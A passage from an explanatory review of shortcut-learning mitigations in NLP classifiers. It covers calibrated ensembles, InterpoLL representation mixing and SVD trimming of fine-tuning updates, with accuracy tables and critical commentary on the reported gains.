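| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The robust models came from several kinds of training, including the removal of spurious features, so the table does not isolate the cost of down-weighting. It does show that a robust model can learn something new even if its ID accuracy is lower. Part of the 1.6-point ID gain over the ordinary model could still be the usual benefit of averaging any two models.

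Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the logits of two calibrated models is the best way to combine them on ID data if the labels are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the label. In practice they average probabilities, which they found somewhat more reliable on OOD data. The proof does not cover OOD accuracy, because calibration on ID data does not carry over to other data.

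The earlier two-cue example shows when the ensemble works. Suppose the ordinary model uses only the bias cue, with 95% confidence, and the robust model uses only the core cue, with 85% confidence.

| Test data | Ordinary | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, bias cue right 95% of the time | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Bias cue missing | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Bias cue present but uninformative | 50% | 85% | 50% |
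| Bias cue always wrong | 0% | 85% | 0% |

If the cue is missing, the ordinary model favors no class, so the robust model determines the ensemble's prediction. This resembles one of the natural shifts, in which the training photos of bears show sloth bears with shaggy manes and the test photos show polar bears and brown bears. If the cue is present but misleading, the ordinary model's confident wrong prediction overrides the robust model's. The strength of the cue varies in real data, so the ensemble's accuracy can fall between those of the two models. Kumar and colleagues found this on three artificial shifts that reversed the correlation between the cue and the label.

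HANS belongs in the third row because every pair has full word overlap. This explains why adding the biased model back to product of experts sharply reduced accuracy on HANS.

### Mixing in features of conflicting samples

Interpolated learning (InterpoLL) gives every sample its full weight and weakens the shortcut inside the network's representation. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small auxiliary model and treat the samples it gets wrong as the minority. Each remaining sample xᵢ then gets a random minority partner xⱼ with the same label, and the main model's classifier receives a mixture of their representations:

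z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5

The method doesn't change any labels, and it leaves minority samples unmixed. In the paper's example, "male" is common in comments labelled non-toxic, so the method mixes such a comment with a non-toxic one that contains "female". The word then predicts the label less reliably, and the comment still contributes a full gradient. Since each sample keeps its label and weight, the balance of labels in the loss matches the original data.

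The table compares this method with others that Korakakis and colleagues ran themselves, five times each. The OOD tests are HANS for MNLI, FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER and PAWS for QQP.

| Training | MNLI, ID | MNLI, OOD | FEVER, ID | FEVER, OOD | QQP, ID | QQP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 61.9% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
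| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 71.9% | 87.1% | 62.4% | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 68.7% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL lost 0.3 to 0.6 points of in-distribution accuracy, about as much as the spread between runs, and had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy on all three tasks. If every gain in robustness required some loss of in-distribution accuracy, InterpoLL should have lost the most. However, the gain on PAWS is ambiguous without separate figures for each label.

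The drop in accuracy was larger on FDCL18, a set of tweets labelled for abuse. InterpoLL lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 78.8% and raised accuracy on minority groups from 35.6% to 61.2%. Product of experts did worse than InterpoLL on both measures, with 69.5% on average and 53.1% on minority groups. Korakakis and colleagues acknowledge that InterpoLL can lower in-distribution accuracy.

Reversing the mixing, so that majority features were added to minority samples, improved accuracy on majority samples and lowered it on minority ones. So it matters which samples lose some of their distinctive features. But the standard version also uses minority samples in the loss many more times, as mixing partners, and some of its benefit may come from this implicit up-weighting.

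The auxiliary model found 95% of the true minority samples in MNLI, but the paper does not report how many of the samples it flagged were merely difficult or mislabelled. In a test with 5% wrong labels, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MNLI and ordinary training scored 41.8%. The result is hard to interpret because ordinary training should not normally lose over 40 points from so little noise. InterpoLL also raised HANS accuracy by four to seven points on eight larger models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the paper gives no in-distribution figures for them.

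### Trimming the fine-tuning update

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) leave training unchanged and edit the finished model. For each weight matrix, they compute the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). Singular value decomposition splits this change into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. They keep the largest components, discard the rest and add the result back to the base weights.

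They tested this on instruction-tuned language models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, and measured bias as the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The reductions ranged from 23%, on MNLI with the 1-billion-parameter model, to 68%, on CivilComments with the smallest model. On FEVER, the two larger models had reductions of 34% and 44%. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but 68% corresponds to about three times.

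The two-point limit applies to accuracy on evaluation sets that weight the groups equally, not to ID accuracy. On such a set, overall accuracy stays the same if gains on the minority equal losses on the majority. For example, a model with 91% accuracy on the majority and 71% on the minority has a balanced accuracy of 81%. Shrinking the gap by 68% at the same balanced accuracy leaves 84.2% and 77.8%. If nine tenths of ID samples belong to the majority, ID accuracy falls from 89.0% to 83.6%. The method may therefore reduce ID accuracy substantially without this showing in its evaluation.

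Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the task mainly in the large components and shortcuts in the small ones. Keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked less well, so the choice of components matters. But they acknowledge that the reduction in bias could also come from undoing part of the fine-tuning. In an extreme case, they added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive ones. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on reviews where the marker was uninformative, compared with 88% for the base model. Keeping 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87% simply by bringing the model back towards its original weights.
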